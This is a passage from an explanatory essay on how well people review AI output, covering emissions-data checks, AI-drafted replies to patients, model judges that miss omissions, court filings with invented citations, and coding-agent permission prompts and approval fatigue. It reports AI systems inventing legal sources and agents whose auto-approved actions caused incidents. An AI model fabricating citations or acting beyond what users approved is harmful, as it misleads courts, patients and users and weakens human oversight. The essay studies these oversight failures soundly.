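I would therefore hesitate to drop the requirement in an office where most extracted figures are right. Only three of the seven scored figures in the experiment were right, so reducing wrong rejections could raise the overall score only a little. It would matter much more in an ordinary batch. Splitting the work makes more sense when a missed error is very expensive.

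### Bonuses and first impressions

The bonus made no measurable difference, but it averaged only 7.5 pence per participant, so this is weak evidence about whether money makes reviewers more careful. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback did improve their performance.

The first three suggestions made no measurable difference either, although Beck and colleagues had expected them to leave a lasting impression of the AI. This may be because participants who missed the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. Three correct suggestions are also very few, whereas the accounts clerk who stopped opening unflagged invoices had seen the software get them right for months.

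### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected correct figures more often, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed about as well as the favourable group.

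Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but the regression in the dissertation doesn't fully support this. Participants with favourable attitudes had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure than the sceptics, but the differences between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else, and between two ethnic groups, were larger.

In the dissertation's figures, the fastest quarter of participants did worse than the rest, but taking longer hardly mattered among the other three quarters. This explains how the preprint can also report almost no correlation between time and accuracy. A company might reasonably look for reviewers who are going implausibly fast, without pushing everyone else to slow down. But nobody randomised speed or attitudes, so the results don't show that changing either would change how many errors people catch.

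The results also don't yet justify hiring only sceptical reviewers, because scepticism was unusually helpful in this study. A participant who rejected every scored figure would have been right 57% of the time, since that share of the figures was wrong.

Suppose that a batch of 1,000 figures contains only 100 errors, and that sceptics miss 30% of the wrong figures and reject 33% of the right ones. On Beck's estimates, favourable reviewers would miss about 37% and reject about 30.5%. They would let through 7 more errors than the sceptics but wrongly reject about 22 fewer correct figures, so they would make fewer mistakes in total. The sceptics would still be the better choice if a missed error did several times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

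### From paid participants to an office

The participants were online workers who had typically completed more than 500 tasks on the same platform. Few of them probably knew much about emissions accounting. An accountant who works with these rules every week should catch far more than 31% of the figures that break them, but probably not many more of the altered digits.

The researchers also chose the tables partly by whether earlier checkers had agreed about them, so the ten aren't a typical batch. Because of this and the planted errors, the overall accuracy of about 67% is a poor guide to accuracy in any particular office.

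Half of the participants saw four wrong figures in ten, and the other half saw seven. Detection rates may be lower where errors are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who look for fraud, defects or medical abnormalities miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the problem was trust in the AI, because no group extracted the figures without a suggestion. Participants who accepted a figure that broke a rule might have picked the same figure themselves, in which case the cause was a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias. The AI label can matter in other work. Dolan (2026) reports that experts accepted wrongly harsh decisions more often when they believed an AI had made them.

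### Matching numbers and applying rules

Suppose a model extracts northern sales of €4.2 million for Priya's quarterly report and shows her the source table beside the figure. The figure matches the table, but it includes pumps sold to a sister company, and the firm's rule is to leave such sales out. Priya would immediately catch a misreading such as €2.4 million by checking the table, but she would notice the sister-company sales only if she already knew both the rule and what the table includes.

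Ordinary software could do much of the matching. If the extraction tool records which cell a figure came from, a simple program can compare the two and catch every altered digit. Reviewers could then spend their time on the rules.

A list of rules at the bottom of the screen is evidently not enough. Asking Priya a specific question, such as whether the figure includes sales to other companies in the group, might work better. It would at least make it harder to approve the number just because it matches the source table. Beck and colleagues didn't test this, and somebody would have to know which questions to ask.

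Beck concludes that errors of this kind need expert review. Since experts are scarce, the emissions project called on them mainly when its two ordinary checkers disagreed. This works well for altered digits, because if each checker independently has an 82% chance of catching one, both will miss it only about 3% of the time.

Each checker has a 31% chance of detecting an error that breaks a rule, so both will miss it 48% of the time. They will disagree, and so bring in an expert, 43% of the time. Training should improve these odds, but checkers who attended the same training may share the same gaps. They will then agree on the wrong answer more often than this calculation implies.

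## AI-drafted replies to patients: what doctors corrected and what they sent

A doctor who checks a drafted reply to a patient relies on the patient's message, the medical record and their own training, because there is no source table to compare the draft with. The most serious mistake may be an omission.

Patients in the United States can message their clinicians through a portal, a secure website connected to their health record. Message numbers rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. To reduce the workload, Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, has added a language model that drafts replies inside the clinician's inbox (*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, 2026). Clinicians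 see the draft with the patient's message and can edit it, send it unchanged, or ignore it and write their own.

### Four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, one a possible blood clot and the other diabetic ketoacidosis in a child.

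Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood that can be fatal without prompt treatment. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it is easy to mistake for a stomach virus. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the child had textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the error. All the advice in such a draft could be good for a child who does have a virus, so a doctor who checks it for false statements may find none.

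PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix each of the four errors, and only one doctor fixed them all. The doctors' average detection rate of about a third was close to the 31% that online workers achieved on emissions figures that broke a reporting rule, even though the doctors were qualified and were answering the kind of message they get at work.

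Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. For every error, at least four other doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would therefore have counted these doctors' reviews as careful, even though they missed the error.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Since only one doctor had fixed every error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent a patient a faulty one. Biro and colleagues suggest automation complacency as one reason doctors sent faulty replies, because most of the drafts were fine.

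With only 20 doctors, the rates are very uncertain. If five of the 20 catch an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from 11% to 47%, so the experiment can't show which of the four errors was hardest to catch. It is much better evidence that doctors commonly miss at least one, since 19 of the 20 did.

The patients were also fictional. A doctor who knew the child might have remembered a family history of diabetes, and would have had a stronger reason to be careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a higher share than doctors see in practice, and people may pay less attention when errors are rarer. For comparison, Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented cancer patients risked severe harm or death.

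All of the doctors worked from drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, though some probably would have. The outdated vaccine advice is easier to attribute to the draft, although a doctor who hadn't kept up with the guidance could have written that too.

### Drafts in working inboxes

Records from a large New York health system show that 75 clinicians started from the AI draft only 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024 (Mandal and colleagues, 2025, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*). When they did, they took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

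The 24-second saving is small, and the drafts may not have caused it. Clinicians chose when to use drafts, and they may have used them for simpler messages.

The software also drafted replies to every message, although 80% of the messages were never answered. The 19.4% must therefore be a share of the answered messages, because otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. Out of 100 messages, about 20 got a reply, and four of those replies used the draft. At 24 seconds each, the four drafts saved about 96 seconds in total. If clinicians spent one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts, that would cancel the saving.

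Other hospitals have had similar trouble saving time:

| Setting | How often clinicians used the draft | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 75 clinicians | 19.4% | Median response 24 seconds shorter with a draft |
| Stanford, 162 clinicians | 20% | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
| San Diego, 122 physicians | Not reported | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |
| A hospital outside the English-speaking world | 58% | Faster writing, cancelled out by slower reading |

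The Stanford results come from *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and the San Diego results from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). The last row is from *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians at Stanford reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, so a draft may make answering feel easier without making it faster.

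### The work of editing

A Dartmouth College study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much work it would take to correct the drafts. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies. They used nearly all of these for training and tested the models on about 700 other messages, some of them partly synthetic.

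Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. The researchers predicted the edits from the differences between each model's draft and a reply that a clinician had written independently. They didn't watch anyone edit because their hospital doesn't allow the models to be used on live messages.

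The comparison works sentence by sentence. Let *M* be the number of sentences in the draft that match the clinician's reply, *A* the number the clinician would have to add, and *D* the number they would have to delete. The score is

2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

Scores range from 0, for a draft with nothing usable, to 1, for a draft that needs no changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing.

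That modest apparent saving comes from a formula that compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing the whole reply. A clinician who starts with a blank page has nothing to delete. On average, Gemini's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, and the clinician wanted only 20% of each draft. For a five-sentence reply, the draft would be roughly eleven sentences long, and the clinician would keep two, delete nine and write another three. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, but the clinician has to read it first. Whether the draft saves any time depends on how long the reading takes, which the researchers plan to measure.

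Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft to benefit substantially.

Models without special training or instructions also asked about symptoms less often than clinicians did, in 2% of replies against 36%. The models offered a treatment plan more often, in 82% of replies against 19%. In one example from the announcement, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

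### Careful review or dislike

Clinicians may have ignored four out of five drafts because they found mistakes in them, and there is some evidence that they did check. The San Diego physicians spent longer reading once they had drafts, and examples from that study show them keeping the pleasantries but changing the substance. In another trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits, far below the 35% to 45% of faulty drafts that the doctors in Biro's study sent unedited.

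Most of the evidence, though, suggests that whether clinicians use a draft is largely a matter of taste. Clinicians in New York preferred short, informative drafts, and support staff liked a warmer tone than physicians did. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the instructions to the model. Clinicians also differ widely. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly worse than Gemini's. A clinician could easily reject a safe draft because they would have worded it differently.

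None of these field studies reports whether clinicians rejected wrong drafts more often than correct ones, so the rate at which they used drafts is very weak evidence of how often they caught errors. A hospital could test this by having experts grade a random sample of drafts and then comparing how often clinicians had used the good and bad ones.

When clinicians reject drafts for their style, they also keep some errors from reaching patients by accident. Suppose that clinicians answer 1,000 messages, that 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, and that clinicians choose drafts without regard to accuracy. If they use 20% of the drafts, they will use ten faulty ones. If they then miss two thirds of the errors, as the doctors in Biro's study did, about seven will reach patients. If the supplier makes the drafts more pleasant to read and clinicians use 58% of them, about 19 errors will reach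 patients, even though the drafts are as accurate as before.

Patients aren't necessarily worse off in the second case, because clinicians' own replies also contain errors. But a hospital that treats rising use of the drafts as a sign of success should also check whether they are becoming more accurate.

### Model judges and missing facts

If busy doctors miss two errors in three, a second model might be able to check the draft for them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* on a related kind of document, the notes that AI "scribes" write from recordings of medical consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors.

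The researchers checked notes against the transcripts and corrected them, then made flawed copies with one change each. In 293 copies they removed a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in 202 they added or altered one. A model "judge" assessed notes against the transcripts. The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether it checked for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

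The main measure is how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the original, with ties counting as half. If the judge scores the flawed copy lower in 30 pairs out of 100, the same in 65 and higher in five, its result is 0.30 + 0.325, or about 0.63. Guessing would give 0.50.

The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on text the researchers had added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where the worst judge did no better than chance. Omissions were probably harder to catch because a missing allergy, unlike an invented diagnosis, gives the judge no sentence to look up in the transcript.

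Even 0.63 overstates how well the judges would do in real use, where they have to decide whether to flag a single note without a perfect copy to compare it with. Among the judges that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of the complete ones.

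### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. In their pipeline, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second removes the weak ones, leaving about 38, and grades those by importance. A third checks whether each fact is in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The researchers also tested a cheaper version that lists and checks the facts in a single request to one model that reasons before answering.

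| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single request catches more and costs a tenth as much, but gives the reviewer only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check the note for the patient's clindamycin allergy without rereading everything. The rule about critical facts also matters, because averaging the results for all 38 facts works much less well. One missing fact hardly changes the average.

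Both methods still miss most omissions. Suppose 150 notes out of 1,000 have one, which is close to the share in the researchers' audit of commercial scribes. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag 37 of those 150, along with 23 complete notes. A doctor who checked the 60 flagged notes would find a lot of errors with little work. But 12% of the unflagged notes would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check, so skipping them would be a serious mistake.

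The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at noticing added or altered content. When the researchers used the share of facts present as its score, it got 0.66 on those errors, below all eight original judges. A hospital would need a second check for invented facts. Neither method did well when the main statement of a fact was missing but a mention remained elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind.

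Fox and colleagues collect published figures for human reviewers in their appendix, though they didn't test any people themselves. The doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words in radiology reports, which are easier to notice because the sentence is often visibly incomplete.

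The best automatic checks scored in the same range as Biro's doctors and below the other two groups, although the tasks are too different for a proper ranking. Unlike the models, the doctors weren't especially bad at catching omissions, but the study had only 20 people and two errors of each kind, so this is weak evidence about reviewers in general. The result may also depend on the document, since a patient's message is much quicker to reread than a forty-page contract.

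Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the pipeline is the team's own design. Fox was also the doctor who reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which was which. The researchers have published their test notes, prompts and results, so others can check the main findings.

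The ordinary judges were also at a disadvantage because they had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let one reason, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes, still well below the 0.79 that a simpler version of the pipeline reached on the same notes. A Gemini model also did poorly on omissions, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models.

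The results on real notes were less clear. The researchers ran the pipeline on 261 notes from three commercial scribes, and it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. That review may have missed omissions in some of the flagged notes, so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower. Even so, a hospital would have to test the pipeline on its own notes before relying on it.

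Replies to patients would be harder still. A consultation note should record what was said, so a list of facts from the transcript covers most of what belongs in it, but a reply also has to show medical judgement. The draft for the child with ketoacidosis could have mentioned every symptom in the parent's message and still attributed them to a virus. A list of facts from the message about nausea wouldn't include pregnancy, because the patient hadn't mentioned it.

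## Court filings and reports that went out with invented sources

An invented court case should be much easier to catch than a missing allergy, and the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents.

Lawyers have kept citing invented cases in court filings since 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief that she had drafted largely or wholly with AI and hadn't verified (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Other cases are more informative because the firm had a system for checking citations and it didn't work.

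### Sullivan & Cromwell

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found false citations in it. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them a week after the filing. Two days later he sent the judge a letter of apology, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), which admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

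The firm had rules against this. Its lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked who had completed them. The training covered the need to "trust nothing and verify everything" and what had happened to lawyers who hadn't. The office manual required lawyers to check every AI answer and citation independently. The court also had a rule that warns lawyers about generative AI by name and reminds them to verify computer-generated content, as Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes.

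Whoever prepared the motion didn't follow the AI policy, so the first check apparently never happened. The firm also has a separate process for reviewing legal citations, whatever their origin, but that review missed the errors. Dietderich didn't explain who did the review or how. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or may have checked the format of the citations but not the cases themselves.

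His list of corrections gives a better idea of how well the process worked. It has 21 entries for the motion, some for errors he attributed at least partly to people, and another 21 for five other documents in the same matter, in which the firm found no AI errors. Most of the errors in those five documents are small, such as a wrong page or paragraph number, though one passage confused a section of the bankruptcy code with a procedural rule. If the firm is right that AI didn't cause these errors, its reviewers were already missing ordinary human mistakes, and AI added more serious ones.

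A month earlier, Boies Schiller had made a similar mistake itself. In a lawsuit against Amazon over supplement labels, a lawyer's team used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts of a brief, and the tool introduced a false citation. A fifth-year associate assigned to check the citations missed it, Riley reports in *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (2026). This was an unwanted change, like the altered price in clause 30, and a comparison with the earlier drafts would have marked the citation as new.

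### Leaving the check to somebody else

The Sethi Law Group, a California immigration firm, had law graduates without licences choose the cases and write the legal arguments for its briefs. Mike Sethi, who appears to have run the firm, signed the briefs. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" in these drafts. They said this was because the firm had banned AI and told the writers to check their own citations.

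One of the briefs cited two cases that did not exist and attributed invented or misplaced quotations to two real ones. The opposing government lawyers didn't point this out. Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that they were typing errors. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

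In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *LNU v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. The judges would have considered a lighter penalty if the lawyers had been honest about the errors. The court also said that a lawyer who signs a brief has to read every case it cites and make sure the case supports the argument, whether the draft came from an AI tool, a subordinate or the lawyer's own research.

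Extra reviewers help less when each sees the others' signatures as a reason not to check. In a Kansas case described in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed off on them without checking them. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another week another AI hallucination sanction with a twist* describes a partner who blamed the contract lawyer who drafted a brief and the junior lawyer supposed to be supervising. The court answered that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make sure a signed brief is properly supported.

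Opposing lawyers can catch false citations before the court relies on them, as they did with Sullivan & Cromwell's, but they often have little reason to look. *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that many citations support points nobody disputes, and that tracking them all down costs the client money. Some judges now expect lawyers to check the other side's citations anyway. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeal judges scolded two opposing lawyers for not reporting false citations. One of the lawyers had read the briefs but hadn't concentrated on that part because it wasn't her client's issue.

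### Real cases that don't support the argument

When Sethi asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to correct his brief, he replaced the invented "Lay v. Holder" and "Eduardo v. Garland" with two real cases, *Lai v. Holder* and *Udo v. Garland* respectively. But he had cited "Lay" to show that courts shouldn't discount evidence just because a witness can't attend, and *Lai* doesn't discuss that. He had cited "Eduardo" mainly on the use of reports about conditions in an asylum seeker's country, and *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to distinguish an earlier case.

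The judges inferred that the lawyers had chosen the closest real names to hide where the errors came from. Whatever the motive, a reviewer who checked only whether the cases existed would have approved the corrected brief.

Another lawyer's "corrected" filing still contained some of the false citations that her opponents had already pointed out to her, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026). She conceded that she hadn't independently verified them.

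The Ninth Circuit judges thought that misdescribed cases might do more damage in the long run than invented ones, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. Their own order contains a similar mistake. It cites the Stanford test of legal research tools for hallucination rates of 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis, but the study found the reverse. A quick check would miss the error because the study exists and contains both numbers.

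### Reports by consultants and governments

In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quote from a court judgment. One of the invented works was a book attributed to a real law professor. Rudge found it odd that he had never heard of the book, because he knew the field well.

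Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed in it that it had used a GPT-4o model, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. It maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Apparently nobody at Deloitte had looked up the invented works. The department had published the report with those references in it, so its staff either left the checking to Deloitte or checked something other than whether the works existed.

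If Deloitte's recommendations were unaffected, they can't have depended on the invented sources. Sethi and Rounds argued similarly in their defence that their false citations concerned points that were neither decisive nor hotly contested. The judges replied that such citations are useless padding if they don't matter, and that they need real authority behind them anyway. The argument may still help explain why these errors go unnoticed, because a reader who already accepts a statement has no reason to check its source.

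South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026 because some of the references were fictitious. A reviewer who looked up every reference would have found the fictitious ones, so presumably nobody did before the draft came out. A major report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG was also found to be full of hallucinations, according to Hale (2026).

### Counting the cases

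Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of AI hallucinations in court cases. He started it in April 2025, after noticing while teaching how little data there was. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels them. He generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

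The database grew from 1,352 cases in spring 2026 to 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

This total doesn't tell us how often review fails. Suppose that people prepare *N* drafts containing hallucinated material, that review catches a share *d* of them before filing, and that a share *c* of the rest end up in the database. The number of recorded cases is then

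*N*(1 − *d*)*c*

The only figure we know is the 2,334 faulty filings in the database. Take two invented cases. If there were 500,000 faulty drafts and half of the faulty filings end up in the database, 4,668 got past review and reviewers caught 99% of the faulty drafts. If there were 40,000 faulty drafts and only a tenth of the faulty filings end up there, 23,340 got past review and reviewers caught 42%. We can't rule out either case from the database, because a draft that a reviewer corrected in time leaves no public record.

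Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes the same point about an earlier count of 719, which was tiny compared with the number of lawsuits in the United States each year. But most of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, so their total is the wrong baseline for judging how well people review AI output.

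The database is also a skewed sample of error types. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions probably make up more than 26% of the errors lawyers file, because courts are less likely to notice them.

Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He largely credits better AI models, but some of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Subtracting the 2026 counts from his total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of only 712 in December 2025, when he was adding five or six a day. Even a full month at that rate wouldn't account for the other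 232 cases, so he is probably still finding older ones, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise too.

### Is it only carelessness?

Invented cases in court filings are largely lapses of discipline, so they tell us little about how well review works when people do it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) recounts one example, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a New York lawyer described manually checking case names against legal databases. The judge didn't believe she had done this, because any such check would have exposed the fakes instantly.

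A firm that relies on review also has to account for the times when nobody does it. Suppose that looking up citations catches 98% of the invented ones, and that staff look them up for 80% of filings. The firm then catches about 78% of invented citations, and almost all of those it misses are in filings that nobody checked. Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules and training meant to prevent this, and a third training module would probably have added little.

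The reply also doesn't fit every case. Boies Schiller did assign an associate to check the citations in the Amazon brief, and the associate still missed the false one. Perhaps the associate was careless, but a long list of mostly correct citations also makes it easy to become complacent.

Software is a better answer for this check, because a program doesn't skip it when a deadline is close. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers developers a tool that checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. A firm could run such a tool on every filing and make a lawyer resolve each flag before the document goes out. Hicks, writing for the project, stresses that the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the argument. A lawyer who sees that every citation has passed may be tempted not to read the cases, so the software should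 show clearly what it has checked.

### Losing the skill to check

Invented sources may soon be a smaller part of the problem. An analysis reported by *Nature* and summarised in UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* found that the newest models almost never make up academic references. If that happens, reviewers will spend more of their checking time reading real cases and deciding whether each one supports the argument, which takes legal skill.

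In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, a New York copyright case, Judge Arun Subramanian asked the defence's lead lawyer whether some quotations and a case citation in a brief came from unchecked use of AI. In September 2026, after hearing the explanation, he imposed no sanction but called the episode a "wakeup call" and told lead lawyers who use AI to confirm that every citation, quotation and legal proposition has been double-checked. His instruction suggests that the brief had been checked too superficially or not at all.

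He also warned that relying too much on AI may stunt the development of young lawyers. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) explains why this could weaken review. Junior lawyers learn to recognise a bad argument by researching and writing arguments themselves. If AI takes over that work, firms will depend on reviewers who have had less of this practice.

This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that 21% of first-year medical students in a Yale study said an AI note-taking tool might reduce their ability to learn to write good notes. That is their opinion, not a measured loss of skill, and the students who revised their own notes with AI drafts generally kept up the quality. Lost skill also doesn't explain the invented cases, since a first-year law student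 can look up a case name.

Subramanian suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. This would give junior lawyers practice, and they would know the cases before they saw the AI's interpretation of them. It would also use up many of the hours AI is supposed to save. He cautioned clients against demanding AI-assisted briefs merely to cut their bills.

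## Permission prompts: what people approve when asked many times

A law firm can withdraw a faulty brief and file a corrected one, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to recover a deleted folder. Software that acts for its user therefore often proposes an action and waits for the user to allow or refuse it.

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to send the final sales report to her distributors. It may ask separately to open the finance folder, search her contacts, change who can see a shared file and send the first email. Each request is a permission prompt. Priya can allow the action once, refuse it or, in many products, tell the software to stop asking about actions of that kind. Some systems also let her change the details before the action runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives Amazon's Bedrock Agents as an example of such a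 system.

Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network when it is in manual mode. In plan mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it studies a project and presents a written plan for approval before editing anything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people who are asked many times stop looking closely at what they approve. It resembles automation complacency but is harder to detect. The accounts clerk who stopped opening unflagged invoices left them unopened, but a tired user still answers every prompt, so the log looks the same as it would after a careful review.

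### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

On its own, the 97% proves almost nothing. If *e* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *o* the share of harmless prompts that users refuse, then the share they refuse overall is

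*ed* + (1 − *e*)*o*

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Users would refuse about 3% of all prompts whether they caught every dangerous command and refused 2.9% of the harmless ones, or caught no dangerous commands and refused 3% of the harmless ones.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission prompts for shell commands or used a mode that skips nearly all prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Many users had also written rules broad enough to let almost any program run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved actions the user had allowed to run automatically. Some of these users knew the risk and preferred it to answering hundreds of prompts per session.

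Many developers who review code carefully still approve some of an agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how 203 developers described their work with coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they might need to do because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

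Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because of a deadline. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry more than trust. But people who stop using prompts may still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

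### The planted command

To measure whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

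This is much better evidence than the approval rate, because every tester should have refused the dangerous command. Testers who met it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The second rate is only slightly higher than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, and most of those prompts are harmless.

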